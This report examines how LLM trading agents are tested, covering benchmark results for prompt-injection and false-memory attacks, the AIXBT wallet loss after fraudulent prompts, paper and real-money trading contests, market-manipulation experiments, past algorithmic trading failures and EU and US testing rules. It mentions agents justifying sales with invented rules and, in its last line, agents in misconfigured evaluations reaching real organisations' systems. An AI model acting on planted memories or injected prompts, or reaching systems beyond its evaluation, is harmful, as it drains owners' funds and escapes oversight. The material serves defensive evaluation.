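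Patlan and colleagues then tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 in the benchmark. They define attack success as the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The table gives results for two of the models on 78 trading tasks and 390 attacks. The cautious prompt contains a warning about harmful instructions, and the confirmation prompt contains an instruction to get the user's approval before any transaction.

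| Model and prompt | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of prompt injection | Success of false memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, standard | 74 of 78 | Under 1% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, cautious | 73 of 78 | Under 1% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | 61 of 78 | Under 1% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 68 of 78 | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, cautious | 71 of 78 | 22% | 74% |
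| GPT-4o, confirmation | 11 of 78 | 4% | 44% |

A tester who tried only prompt injection would have concluded that Sonnet 3.7 was almost immune. However, the comparison favours false memories, because the benchmark starts with the false record already in place and doesn't account for the difficulty of planting it. The confirmation prompt also looks better than it is. GPT-4o completed only 11 ordinary tasks with it, probably because the model kept asking for approvals that never came.

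Retraining worked much better in a simpler test. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on examples that included false memories. On single-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85% to 2%, and the model still completed 87% of the tasks when there was no attack. They didn't report the same test for longer tasks, in which the agent has more opportunities to act on a false memory.

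A copied chain would make these tests more realistic. A tester could give an agent a copy of its real wallet, run the agent with and without a false memory, and measure how much money leaves the wallet each time.

### The AIXBT loss

The best-known comparable loss was by AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker got into the bot's dashboard on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the bot then transferred 55.5 ether (about $106,200) from its wallet. The entry is based on a single report.

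People disagree about whether anyone tricked the agent. The bot's account posted that it "got baited", according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. Its maintainer blamed unauthorised access to the dashboard and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*. Na and colleagues cite the case as an example of adversarial inputs steering an agent. Both explanations may be partly right, because the attacker needed the dashboard to deliver the prompts that led to the transfers.

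The attacker here got into the dashboard, whereas the Discord attack needed only a public message. This case is closer to another experiment by Patlan and colleagues, in which the attacker could write directly to the agent's database. Tests of the model's judgement wouldn't have revealed that an outsider could get into the dashboard.

But a test on a copied chain could have shown how much an attacker could take. The tester would assume that the attacker controls everything the agent reads, tell the agent to send away all its money, and see what the wallet allows. Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved addresses, though they warn that it would inconvenience users who often pay new people and that an attacker might be able to edit it. Another option is a spending limit in the wallet's own contract. With a limit of one ether a day that the dashboard couldn't change, the attacker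 would have taken one ether on the first day instead of 55.5.

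## Paper trading, real-money contests and experiments in live markets

A copied blockchain stops at the moment of copying, and none of its other traders can respond to the agent. To see how an agent handles news that nobody has read yet, or how people react to a strange order, a researcher needs a market that is still open. The term "live evaluation" covers three different ways of using one:

- In paper trading, the agent sees current prices and news but trades pretend money, so its orders never reach the market.
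- In a real-money contest or deployment, the agent's orders do reach the market, and somebody gains or loses by them.
- In a field experiment, the researcher deliberately disturbs a market and measures how it responds.

Most live tests of LLM agents use paper trading. The main field experiments on manipulation come from betting and prediction markets, and they tested the markets rather than trading agents.

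### Pretend money on live prices

*LiveTradeBench* tested 21 models in the same agent design, letting them manage simulated portfolios from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The agents invested in 15 large US companies and in ten questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays out if a stated event happens. All 21 gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on shares, but the S&P 500 rose by about 5% over the same period. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, and returns ranged from −58% to +21%. GPT-4.1 came first on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket.

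To check whether the agents were guessing, the researchers recalculated the returns as if each portfolio had been several days out of date. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2%, which suggests that the agents were responding to something useful. For shares, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%, so the test gives little sign of skill there.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, which compares agent designs as well as models, in *When Agents Trade*. They ran each of four designs on five models from 1 August to 30 September 2025, with the same starting capital and one decision a day. The table shows how many of the 20 combinations beat buying and holding the asset.

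| Asset | Buying and holding | Best agent | Worst agent | Agents that beat buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +40.8% | −38.7% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | +23.7% | −13.9% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% | −14.5% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | +39.7% | −13.1% | 5 of 20 |

Only 23 of these 80 results beat buying and holding, and most of those came from the one asset that fell, yet Qian and colleagues conclude that LLM agents consistently outperform that strategy. They also conclude that the agent's design matters more than the model. One design returned exactly the same figures with all five models, but with another, returns on Tesla ranged from −39% to +22% depending on the model.

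Earlier live tests were smaller. Qian and colleagues describe DeepFund as a 24-day test on five US shares, which gives 24 decisions per share. AI-Trader, an open-source project, also streams live prices and news to competing models. Yan and colleagues attacked its design in *TradeTrap*.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 13 April to 13 May 2026. The agents traded 17 US shares and six cryptocurrencies and made a decision every four hours. Besides returns, the researchers scored how well each agent used tools and memory, followed trading rules and worked in a team. During the month, the ranking by return had 19 to 29 reversals between pairs of models in each set-up, while the skill rankings had at most eight. The skill rankings could still be wrong, because a language model did part of the scoring and could favour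 the same agent every day.

The scores for rule-following matter most for safety. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both returned about 5.7% when they had to follow a set of trading rules, but on a combined measure of rule-following from 0 to 1, DeepSeek scored 0.85 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63. An owner who looked only at the two balances would have missed this difference.

### Problems that live dates remove

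Testing on live dates removes look-ahead contamination from training, because a model can't have been trained on prices that don't exist yet. It also prevents a simpler mistake in the test software. Many replays match news to prices by calendar date, so an agent that trades at the 4 p.m. close can read a headline published at 4.05 p.m.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measures how much timing matters, using a rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. With headlines matched by date and trades priced from close to close, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, a result that would have been impossible on a live feed. When each headline arrived at its publication time and trading started at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

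As with any window after a training cutoff, the protection lasts only until later models train on those dates.

### Problems that pretend money keeps

As in a replay, the agent's orders in paper trading don't move the price. LiveTradeBench argues that this hardly matters for a single agent in heavily traded assets. That is reasonable for a few thousand dollars of Nvidia shares, but much less safe for Polymarket questions with few traders. Paper trading also can't test what happens when thousands of agents sell together.

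The simulated broker also fills orders too kindly. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe a service where users set up their own agents to trade crypto derivatives, mostly with $10,000 of pretend money. Three simplifications made its paper accounts unrealistic:

- Every order went through at the current price, with no slippage.
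- No agent paid or received funding, the regular payments that holders of these derivatives make to one another. Traders who bet on rising prices usually pay it, and about 78% of the agents' trades were such bets.
- The service closed failing positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have. This can help an agent, if the price recovers in time, or deepen its loss.

Even with free fills, the agents lost $217,000 after a standard fee between 8 June and 26 July 2026. In mid-August, 15% of the agents active that week were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may overstate how well ordinary customers do. But the human traders paid slippage and funding and most of the agents didn't, so the comparison probably still makes the agents look better than they should.

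A scoring formula can distort results too. Qian and colleagues define "hold" as keeping the current position, but their formula gives the agent a return of zero on any day it holds. Under that formula, an agent that bought Tesla once and then held it for two months would have earned almost nothing, even though the shares rose 47%.

### Why 50 days can't rank the agents

The Sharpe ratio shows how little a short contest can establish. Testers usually calculate it from daily returns and scale it to a year of about 252 trading days:

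annualised Sharpe ratio = √252 × (average daily return above the risk-free rate / daily volatility)

If daily returns are independent, the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the result, is roughly:

standard error ≈ √(252 / number of trading days)

For 50 trading days, the standard error of the annualised Sharpe ratio is √5.04, or about 2.2. GPT-4.1 had the best Sharpe ratio on shares in LiveTradeBench, at 2.64. Its 95% range runs from about −1.8 to 7.0, so the test doesn't show that the agent's true ratio is above zero.

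A true Sharpe ratio of 1 would satisfy many professional investors. It takes 1,008 trading days, or four years, for the standard error to fall to 0.5, which puts a ratio of 1 two standard errors above zero. Even then, the measured ratio would fall short of that threshold half the time by chance, and an 80% chance of clearing it takes about eight years. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* reports resampled results with a median 95% interval 3.9 wide for runs of about a year. The formula gives the same width (2 × 1.96 × 1.0 ≈ 3.9).

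Luck is a bigger problem when choosing the winner of a large contest. If 21 agents had no skill and their results were independent, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 after 50 days by luck alone. Real agents tend to hold the same shares, so their results are partly correlated and the best result from luck alone would be lower.

That overlap helps when a tester compares two agents, because shared luck cancels out. If their daily returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their ratios is about 1.0. The ratios of the best and worst models on shares in LiveTradeBench differed by 2.0, but this is the largest gap among 210 possible pairs, so it is weaker evidence than the same gap would be between two models picked in advance.

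A model's own randomness adds to the problem. In the replays of *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while only 8.7 points separated the best and worst models of 2026. A tester can rerun each model in a replay until the average settles, but a live day happens only once, so the tester has to run all the copies at the same time. Models released later can't join that contest. Yuan and colleagues chose altered past prices for *TraderBench* partly because 50 days per round is too slow for repeated testing.

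As in a replay, it takes far less data to show that an attack changes an agent's decisions. A tester could run two paper accounts side by side and show a false headline to only one. LiveTradeBench, Agent Market Arena and LiveMACE all measured performance instead.

### Agents with real money

Nof1's Alpha Arena made real-money contests popular in October 2025, when it gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto derivatives for a little over two weeks. Over a period that short, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is more than 4.

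A larger deployment gives better evidence about behaviour, if not about skill. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, which ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. In it, 3,505 people each funded an agent with real ether. They could set five sliders, write instructions or pause their agent, but only the agent could choose ordinary trades. All the agents used the same Qwen model and traded the same 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies with no business behind them. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees.

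Owners deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. Only 16% of accounts finished in profit, and the median account kept about half its value. Because the overall share returned was much higher than the median, larger accounts presumably lost a smaller share or kept more of their ether out of the market.

The deployment also produced crowding of the kind that Wang and Saxena simulated. Barton and colleagues report that 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within one hour on 1 March. This happened without an attacker because the agents shared a model, a prompt template and a market feed. It is strong evidence that crowding happens outside simulations. However, the agents were buying, and nobody ran a matching market without them, so we can't tell how far they moved the price.

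The count of 3,878 "sell cascades" is weaker evidence. Barton and colleagues define a cascade as sales by at least ten agents within ten minutes. The agents made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten agents could easily sell within the same ten minutes by chance.

In the later service, which used mostly pretend money, the researchers found that the display affected what agents bought. Each agent saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. Agents bought the third-placed asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list, although the two were otherwise very similar. A manipulator could therefore attract these agents by pushing an asset into third place, without planting any text. A test that supplied every price in one neutral table would miss this weakness.

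### The same agents in replay and live

The ideal comparison would run an agent live, save everything it saw, and replay the same days to the same model later. If the decisions differed no more than they do between ordinary reruns, the tester would know that the replay reproduced the agent's information. Any remaining gap in returns would then come from fills, fees and delays. None of the live benchmarks above reports a comparison like this.

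*PortBench* (2026) combines a historical test with a real-time run of six models from 16 to 31 July 2026, and scores each stage of a decision as well as the outcome. In the real-time run, the stage scores are more useful than the outcomes, because 12 trading days are far too few to compare the models' profits.

Before launching DX Terminal Pro, its team ran a simulated market with 36,651 agents and no real money. The team then revised the agents' prompt 24 times in three weeks, using test runs of about 2,000 agents and 3,000 saved market situations that it could replay with different prompts. In one trial, moving a sentence about fees from the prompt's eighth paragraph to its first raised the share of decisions that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. After other changes, the share of sales that agents justified with an invented rule fell from 57% to 3%.

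Barton and colleagues measured those improvements on test agents, so the measurements don't establish how often the failures occurred with real money. Herding, one of the problems seen in live trading, had already appeared among the simulation's agents. But Barton and colleagues decline to treat the simulation as evidence of reliable trading, because its currency had no value.

They later replayed 416 situations from live operation to several leading models. The models' decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality, though some models were much more consistent than others. Researchers can test a new model on saved situations, but only one decision at a time, since nobody knows what would have happened after a different choice.

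The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a trader whose agent turned a paper account of $100,000 into about $107,000 in 30 days, with drawdowns of up to 22%. He also gave the agent about $30 of real money to bet on the prediction market Kalshi, and it lost all of it. The two results come from different markets, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to using real money.

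### Experiments that moved real prices

Since nobody can rerun a live market without the intervention, economists intervene at random in many markets and compare the averages.

Colin Camerer tried this at racetracks in a study published in 1998. At these tracks the winning bettors share the pool of bets, so a large bet on one horse shortens its odds for everybody. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that Camerer bet on horses chosen at random and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seems to have vanished within around 20 minutes.

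Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. They didn't find the lasting effects that appeared in the later experiment. They also studied attempts to manipulate election betting in the early 20th century, but a historical study has no comparison market that nobody tried to manipulate.

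Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment, with 817 markets on the website Manifold, where people bet mostly for reputation and for money they can give to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bet "yes" in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bet "no" in the second until it fell by 5 points, and placed no bets in the third.

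| Time after the bet | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 7 days | About 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half the effect remained after two months, with a 95% range of about 2.9 to 8.2 points. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders or more activity, and where another forecasting site gave a probability for the same question. A follow-up in markets where people could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results.

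Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that the prices stayed wrong because traders partly learn from the price, so a false price changes what they believe. Inattention may also have contributed. Manifold sets its prices with a rule much like that of the blockchain pools, and a price stays where the last bet left it until somebody trades again. The average market had seen bets worth only about 25 cents in the previous day, while the researchers could spend up to $2 on each.

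They suggest that Camerer got a different result because bettors at a racetrack may broadly agree on what the odds should be. His bets also disappeared after 12 minutes, while theirs stayed.

These experiments cast doubt on Wang and Saxena's assumption that value traders always know what a share is worth. On Manifold, nobody knew the right probability, and much of the error lasted for weeks. A simulated market for a small company with few analysts should probably include buyers who are unsure of its value. Testers could use results like these to set how quickly these buyers respond.

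### Who paid, and why stock exchanges are different

Camerer presumably got his stakes back, but other bettors saw misleading odds for 12 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi paid for their own bets. Their experiment cost at most about $1,100, because they bet no more than $2 a market and placed no bets in a third of the markets. Traders who bet against the false price gained, on average, at Rasooly and Rozzi's expense. But someone who trusted a price of 55% when the true chance was 50% paid about 5 cents too much for each $1 contract.

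The Paris School of Economics gave ethical approval for this design. That approval was appropriate for a website with small stakes, but no university committee can permit manipulation on a stock exchange. Camerer's method would be especially hard to defend there, because placing orders with a plan to cancel them looks like spoofing. Share prices also affect people who aren't trading, for example when a fall forces an investor to sell shares she had pledged against a loan.

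The scale doesn't carry over either. Suppose a company's shares trade $1 billion a day, with daily volatility of 2%. An order for $10 million is 1% of that volume, so by the square-root rule, with its usual constant of 0.5, it moves the price by about 2% × 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.1%. If a researcher bought on some randomly chosen days and sold on others, her orders would create a gap of at most 0.2% between the two groups a day later, because part of the impact fades. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a 0.2% gap, she would need about 1,570 days of each, with orders totalling more than $31 billion. Measuring the price after a few minutes would take far fewer orders, but it couldn't reveal an effect that lasts for weeks. Moving a tiny company's share price would take less money but could more easily harm its investors.

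### Testing between simulation and open trading

Three intermediate methods reduce the danger, and each gives up a different part of the evidence.

| Method | Does the agent get real fills? | Do other traders react? | Who can lose money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent operation | No | No | Nobody |
| Small capped trial | Yes | Very little | The account's owner |
| Play-money market with consent | No | Yes | Nobody |

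In silent operation, a firm connects the agent to its real news feeds and account records but blocks the agent's orders before they reach the broker. The firm's existing traders carry on as usual. This tests more than an ordinary paper account does, because the agent must handle the firm's own delays, missing data and errors. The firm can also run a second copy of the agent with a false headline in its feed and count how many orders change. However, the agent needs its own simulated account, because the firm's real records will still show shares the agent has decided to sell.

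A small capped trial adds real fills and fees. In DX Terminal Pro, the software that traded for each agent could not withdraw money or change the owner's settings. Owners could also limit trade size and slippage, and these limits applied regardless of the model's output. But the slippage limits ranged from 0.1% to 50%, and a 50% limit gives little protection.

Limits on single accounts also can't prevent crowding, such as when 1,544 agents bought the same coin within an hour. A trial with one small account would never reveal that problem. The firm would have to add accounts in stages, sometimes under a regulator's supervision, and check at each stage how often they trade the same way.

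In a play-money market, a tester can let agents and people trade against each other and try attacks that are illegal elsewhere, including fake orders. Participants should agree to this beforehand, though they needn't know which orders are fake. Knowing that some are fake will probably make them more suspicious than traders in real markets, so the test may understate how well an attack works. Prizes or charitable donations would give people a reason to trade carefully. They seem to do so on Manifold, where donations rose more than a hundredfold in the week after the site announced that its currency would soon be worth less when donated to charity.

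## Testing rules for trading algorithms and the failures behind them

Trading firms ran automated programs with real money long before language models existed, and EU law now requires them to test those programs before deploying them. Failures at two American firms, Knight Capital and Infinium, help show which faults testing outside live markets can catch. Neither failure involved a language model or an attacker.

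### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of $3.5 billion in shares and $3.15 billion in short positions, and lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the causes.

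The router split each customer order into smaller ones. An old part of its code, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would have sent orders endlessly if switched on.

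In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch for a different purpose. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August the seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started Power Peg as well.

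According to the SEC, a retest in 2005 could have revealed the problem with the counter. Knight could have connected the router to a fake exchange, sent it an order for 1,000 shares and watched whether it stopped at 1,000. A test of the new code in 2012 would probably have found nothing, because that code worked on every server that had it. Knight would by then have needed an exact copy of all eight servers as they stood on the day to catch the fault offline. The SEC also points out that a second technician could have caught it more easily by checking the installation.

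Knight's $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades also failed, because nothing stopped the router when the account passed it. Knight built up $6.65 billion in positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, so at a steady rate the account would have exceeded its limit within the first second. An offline test with a deliberately faulty router would have shown that the limit had no effect.

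The failure also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight made more than half of all trades. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### Infinium's three seconds

On 3 February 2010 a program at the trading firm Infinium Capital Management sent 6,767 one-contract orders to buy crude oil futures in about three seconds. Within 24 seconds the firm had bought 4,612 contracts of 1,000 barrels each, covering roughly $355 million of oil. It lost about a million dollars, according to the International Business Times' *High-frequency oil trader fined for runaway trades*.

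Infinium's rules called for six to eight weeks of back-testing and a period of simulated trading. But the *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) from CME Group, which runs the exchange, records that someone wrote the final version of the program the night before it ran and back-tested it for one or two hours. CME Group's panel found that the program was meant to trade an energy fund against oil, but a configuration error had swapped the two.

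Three automatic limits should have stopped the program:

| Limit | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| Maximum size of an order | Each order was for only one contract |
| Maximum number of contracts bought or sold | Infinium had set it for the energy fund, not for oil |
| Shutdown at ten trades a second | It malfunctioned, although trades averaged about 190 a second |

The last limit appears in the CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) against the trader who wrote the program. He was "live-testing" it and relied on that shutdown, which had worked many times before.

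A simulated run with the same configuration file would very likely have exposed the swap, because the program would have sent thousands of orders for the wrong product. Six weeks of historical replay might have missed it if the replay used its own settings and left out the firm's limits. The test has to include the configuration and limits that will be used in live trading.

Testing a trading system doesn't make up for missing checks. In another CME Group *Notice of Disciplinary Action*, the exchange's panel found that the trading firm Blue Fire had tested its system before use, but that the system lacked several basic checks on outgoing orders. Managers didn't know whether the program included certain checks.

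### What EU firms must do before a program trades

The EU's detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. They apply to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The testing rules make an exception for programs that only choose investments and leave a person to carry out the orders by hand. For other programs, a firm has to do the following:

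1. **Set a test method.** Before it launches or substantially updates a program, the firm needs a clear method for testing it. The tests must ensure that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off when necessary. Someone whom senior management has chosen must approve the launch.
2. **Use a separate environment.** The firm must run these tests on a system that it keeps apart from live trading. It can build its own or use one from an exchange or a software supplier.
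3. **Test conformance.** The firm must check that the program works correctly with the exchange's order-matching system and reads the exchange's data properly. It must repeat the check when the exchange makes a material change to its systems.
4. **Limit the launch.** The firm must set limits in advance on the number of products and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions.
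5. **Stress the system.** Every year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.
6. **Keep a kill function.** The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, and to trace each order to the program and the trader or client responsible.

The kill function doesn't undo trades. Infinium's 2,155 unfilled orders were cancelled, but the firm still owned 4,612 contracts. RTS 6 also requires an alert within five seconds of a suspicious event, but Infinium's program sent all its orders in less time than that.

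Firms therefore also need controls that act before an order leaves the firm. Under RTS 6, they must block orders with an unusual price, value or size, and cap the number of messages. They must also count a strategy's repeats and disable it after a set number, until a designated employee restarts it. If Infinium had set that number at 100 and counted each order as a repeat, it would have bought at most 100 contracts. For derivatives, firms must set position limits in units that suit the product, but Infinium's second limit used unsuitable units.

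These rules cover malfunctions better than deception. Suppose a firm sent 40,000 messages on its busiest day. It passes the yearly message test if its systems can handle 80,000. If its LLM agent then reads a false report and sells all its shares in one order of normal size and price, neither the stress test nor the order controls would catch it. A firm could reasonably treat a sale based on a hoax as unintended behaviour and test for it under the first requirement, but RTS 6 does not explicitly require a test with false news.

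### American rules put the controls at the broker

In the United States, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers to put limits between the trader and the exchange, but its text does not require testing a trading program before it trades. The broker must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit limit for the customer or a capital limit for the broker itself, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders.

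The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer can't loosen them. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight was already subject to this rule in 2012. In its first review, Knight mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Developers of LLM agents could make the same mistake if they confirm that an agent has a loss limit but don't simulate losses to see whether trading stops.

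SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers securities but not futures. It therefore wouldn't have applied to Infinium's oil trades even if it had existed in February 2010. The exchange punished Infinium under the exchange's own rules for failing to supervise its staff and systems and for letting one employee trade under another's user ID.

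More detailed advice on testing comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. In FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015), it tells member firms that they must have procedures to review and test any trading algorithm they use. It then suggests how to do this:

- Have people other than the program's developers test it.
- Run significant tests on a system that is separate from live trading.
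- Include fast or falling markets in the tests where practicable.
- Start with a small pilot, and expand it only as the results hold up.
- Make sure staff can disable the program in very few steps.

These are suggestions, and FINRA warns that following them wouldn't necessarily satisfy a firm's legal duties.

### Whether the rules reach a retail customer's agent

A private investor who connects an AI agent to her brokerage account isn't an investment firm or a broker, so none of these rules requires her to test the agent. Whether the broker must do anything about it depends on the rule and on how the orders reach the exchange.

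| Rule | Whom it binds | Is a test required before trading? | Does it cover a retail customer's own agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | EU firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access to an exchange | Yes | Not the customer, and the broker's duties are partly unclear |
| Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers with access to a securities exchange or similar trading system | No | Not the customer, but her orders must pass the limits of the broker that sends them to the exchange |
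| Notice 15-09 | FINRA's member firms, as guidance | Yes in general terms, with suggested details | It addresses algorithms that firms use |

SEC staff say that rule 15c3-5 applies to every order, whether a person types it or a computer generates it. If an American customer's agent goes into a loop and sends the same order 500 times, the broker's control on duplicates should reject most of them. But if the agent sells 400 shares because of an arrest that never happened, the order is within every limit and goes through. The rule limits the broker's financial exposure, and a customer who sells her own shares at a bad price creates hardly any.

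The same is true of crowding. If thousands of agents each sell a few shares at once, every order can be within its customer's limit. The protection is even less specific when a retail broker sends its orders through a second broker. The rule then binds only the second broker, and SEC staff treat the retail broker, not the individual investor, as the customer whose credit limit applies.

In the EU, a broker can give a client direct electronic access, which lets the client send orders to the exchange under the broker's trading code. RTS 6 requires the broker to assess the client beforehand and run all these orders through its own controls. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), adds that the broker alone is responsible for compliance if the client isn't an investment firm.

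Most retail customers probably don't have this kind of access, because the broker's app receives the order and decides where to send it. When one market participant's algorithm initiates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA considers the executing firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible under RTS 6. Read broadly, this would make a European broker responsible for agents that its customers connect. But ESMA illustrates the principle with two firms and doesn't discuss retail customers, so it's unclear whether the principle extends to them.

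A broker's built-in agent is more likely to count as the broker's own algorithm. Asking the customer to approve each trade may not change that. ESMA says a program that determines the timing, price or quantity of an order is engaged in algorithmic trading, even if a person authorises the order before it is sent. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade.

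### What supervisors have added for AI

ESMA published this guidance in February 2026. It isn't binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms. It followed a review of order controls across the EU, which ESMA and national regulators began after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had controls but that their quality varied.

Several of ESMA's recommendations fit LLM agents closely. ESMA says firms should consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside supplier or data feed. They should also watch for small adjustments that add up to a large untested change. A firm that rents its model from an AI company would therefore be wise to retest its agent whenever the company updates the model, even if the firm hasn't changed its own code. RTS 6 makes the firm fully responsible for software it buys.

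ESMA also distinguishes between hard blocks, which traders can't override, and soft blocks, which only warn them. Firms must have hard blocks. By the same logic, a 300-share limit on an agent's holdings is a hard block if a separate program rejects any order that would exceed it. Putting the limit in the agent's prompt isn't enough, because the model may not follow it or an attacker may get the model to ignore it.

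Another recommendation addresses the kind of loop that ruined Knight. When a program splits a large order, the firm should check the size of each part and also compare the running total with the original order. ESMA also tells firms to consider generative AI when they set their limits, because the signals it produces can vary even when the inputs stay the same.

The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, so the stricter duties for those uses don't apply to it. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. An agent that interacts directly with people may already have to tell them they are dealing with AI.

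The UK has its own version of the EU testing rules, according to *MiFID RTS 6*, an entry in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) glossary. The FCA reviewed trading firms' algorithm controls in 2025. It also runs AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's support. The scheme resembles a supervised version of the small capped trial and suits a firm that has already finished its offline tests, but it doesn't help a customer who has connected her own agent.

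The Bank of England's 2026 warning about autonomous agents and the questions members of Congress sent to the SEC created no new duties, but they may be timely. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures. The survey covers banks' AI in general, so it doesn't show how many trading programs lack a kill switch.

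### Published designs compared with the rules

Wang and Saxena's FARSIGHT review lets readers compare academic trading agents with these standards. Two experts rated 15 published designs on security and on four aspects of robustness: whether the agent can foresee a crash, react to it, contain its losses and recover. Twelve of the 15 got no credit on at least one of the four aspects of robustness.

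The researchers also audited the code of the seven designs whose code had been released. Ratings based on the code matched those based on the papers in 39 of 63 cases (62%). In the rest, the code was sometimes better than the paper suggested and sometimes worse. Four releases lacked a component described in their paper or documentation, and one of these was missing its risk agent. A firm that chose a design from its paper could therefore believe it had a safeguard that the code lacks.

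| What RTS 6 requires of firms | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Limits on positions before launch | None of the seven releases enforces a position limit outside the model |
| Immediate cancellation of unexecuted orders | None of the 15 papers describes a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model |
| Checks on each order's price, value and size | The seven releases contain no code for sending orders, so there is no live order path to check |
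| Tests on a system separate from live trading | Two releases run code written by the model directly on the host computer, without isolating it |

The rules apply to firms that trade, so the audit doesn't show that the researchers broke them. Its findings are also less serious because the order code is missing, and that is where a developer would normally add many of these controls. But some people may add the order code without the controls, and the most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub.

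The releases have no stop-loss outside the model, but RTS 6 does not require an automatic sale after a loss. It does require limits on orders, positions and risk. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the controls that worked were automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model. A developer who wants to fix one of these designs should start with a position limit and a halt.

Under RTS 6, a firm must test a substantial update to a trading algorithm before using it and record who made the change and who approved it. If an agent rewrote its own trading code every morning, the firm would have to test and approve the new code each time, or restrict the agent to changes the firm had tested in advance.

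### Keeping tests away from live systems

A test can cause losses if any part of it reaches the live system. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight used made-up data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data to quote prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then fixed that system without considering whether others could send mistaken orders.

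AI developers have had similar trouble, and in 2026 they disclosed that agents in misconfigured evaluations had reached the systems of real organisations.

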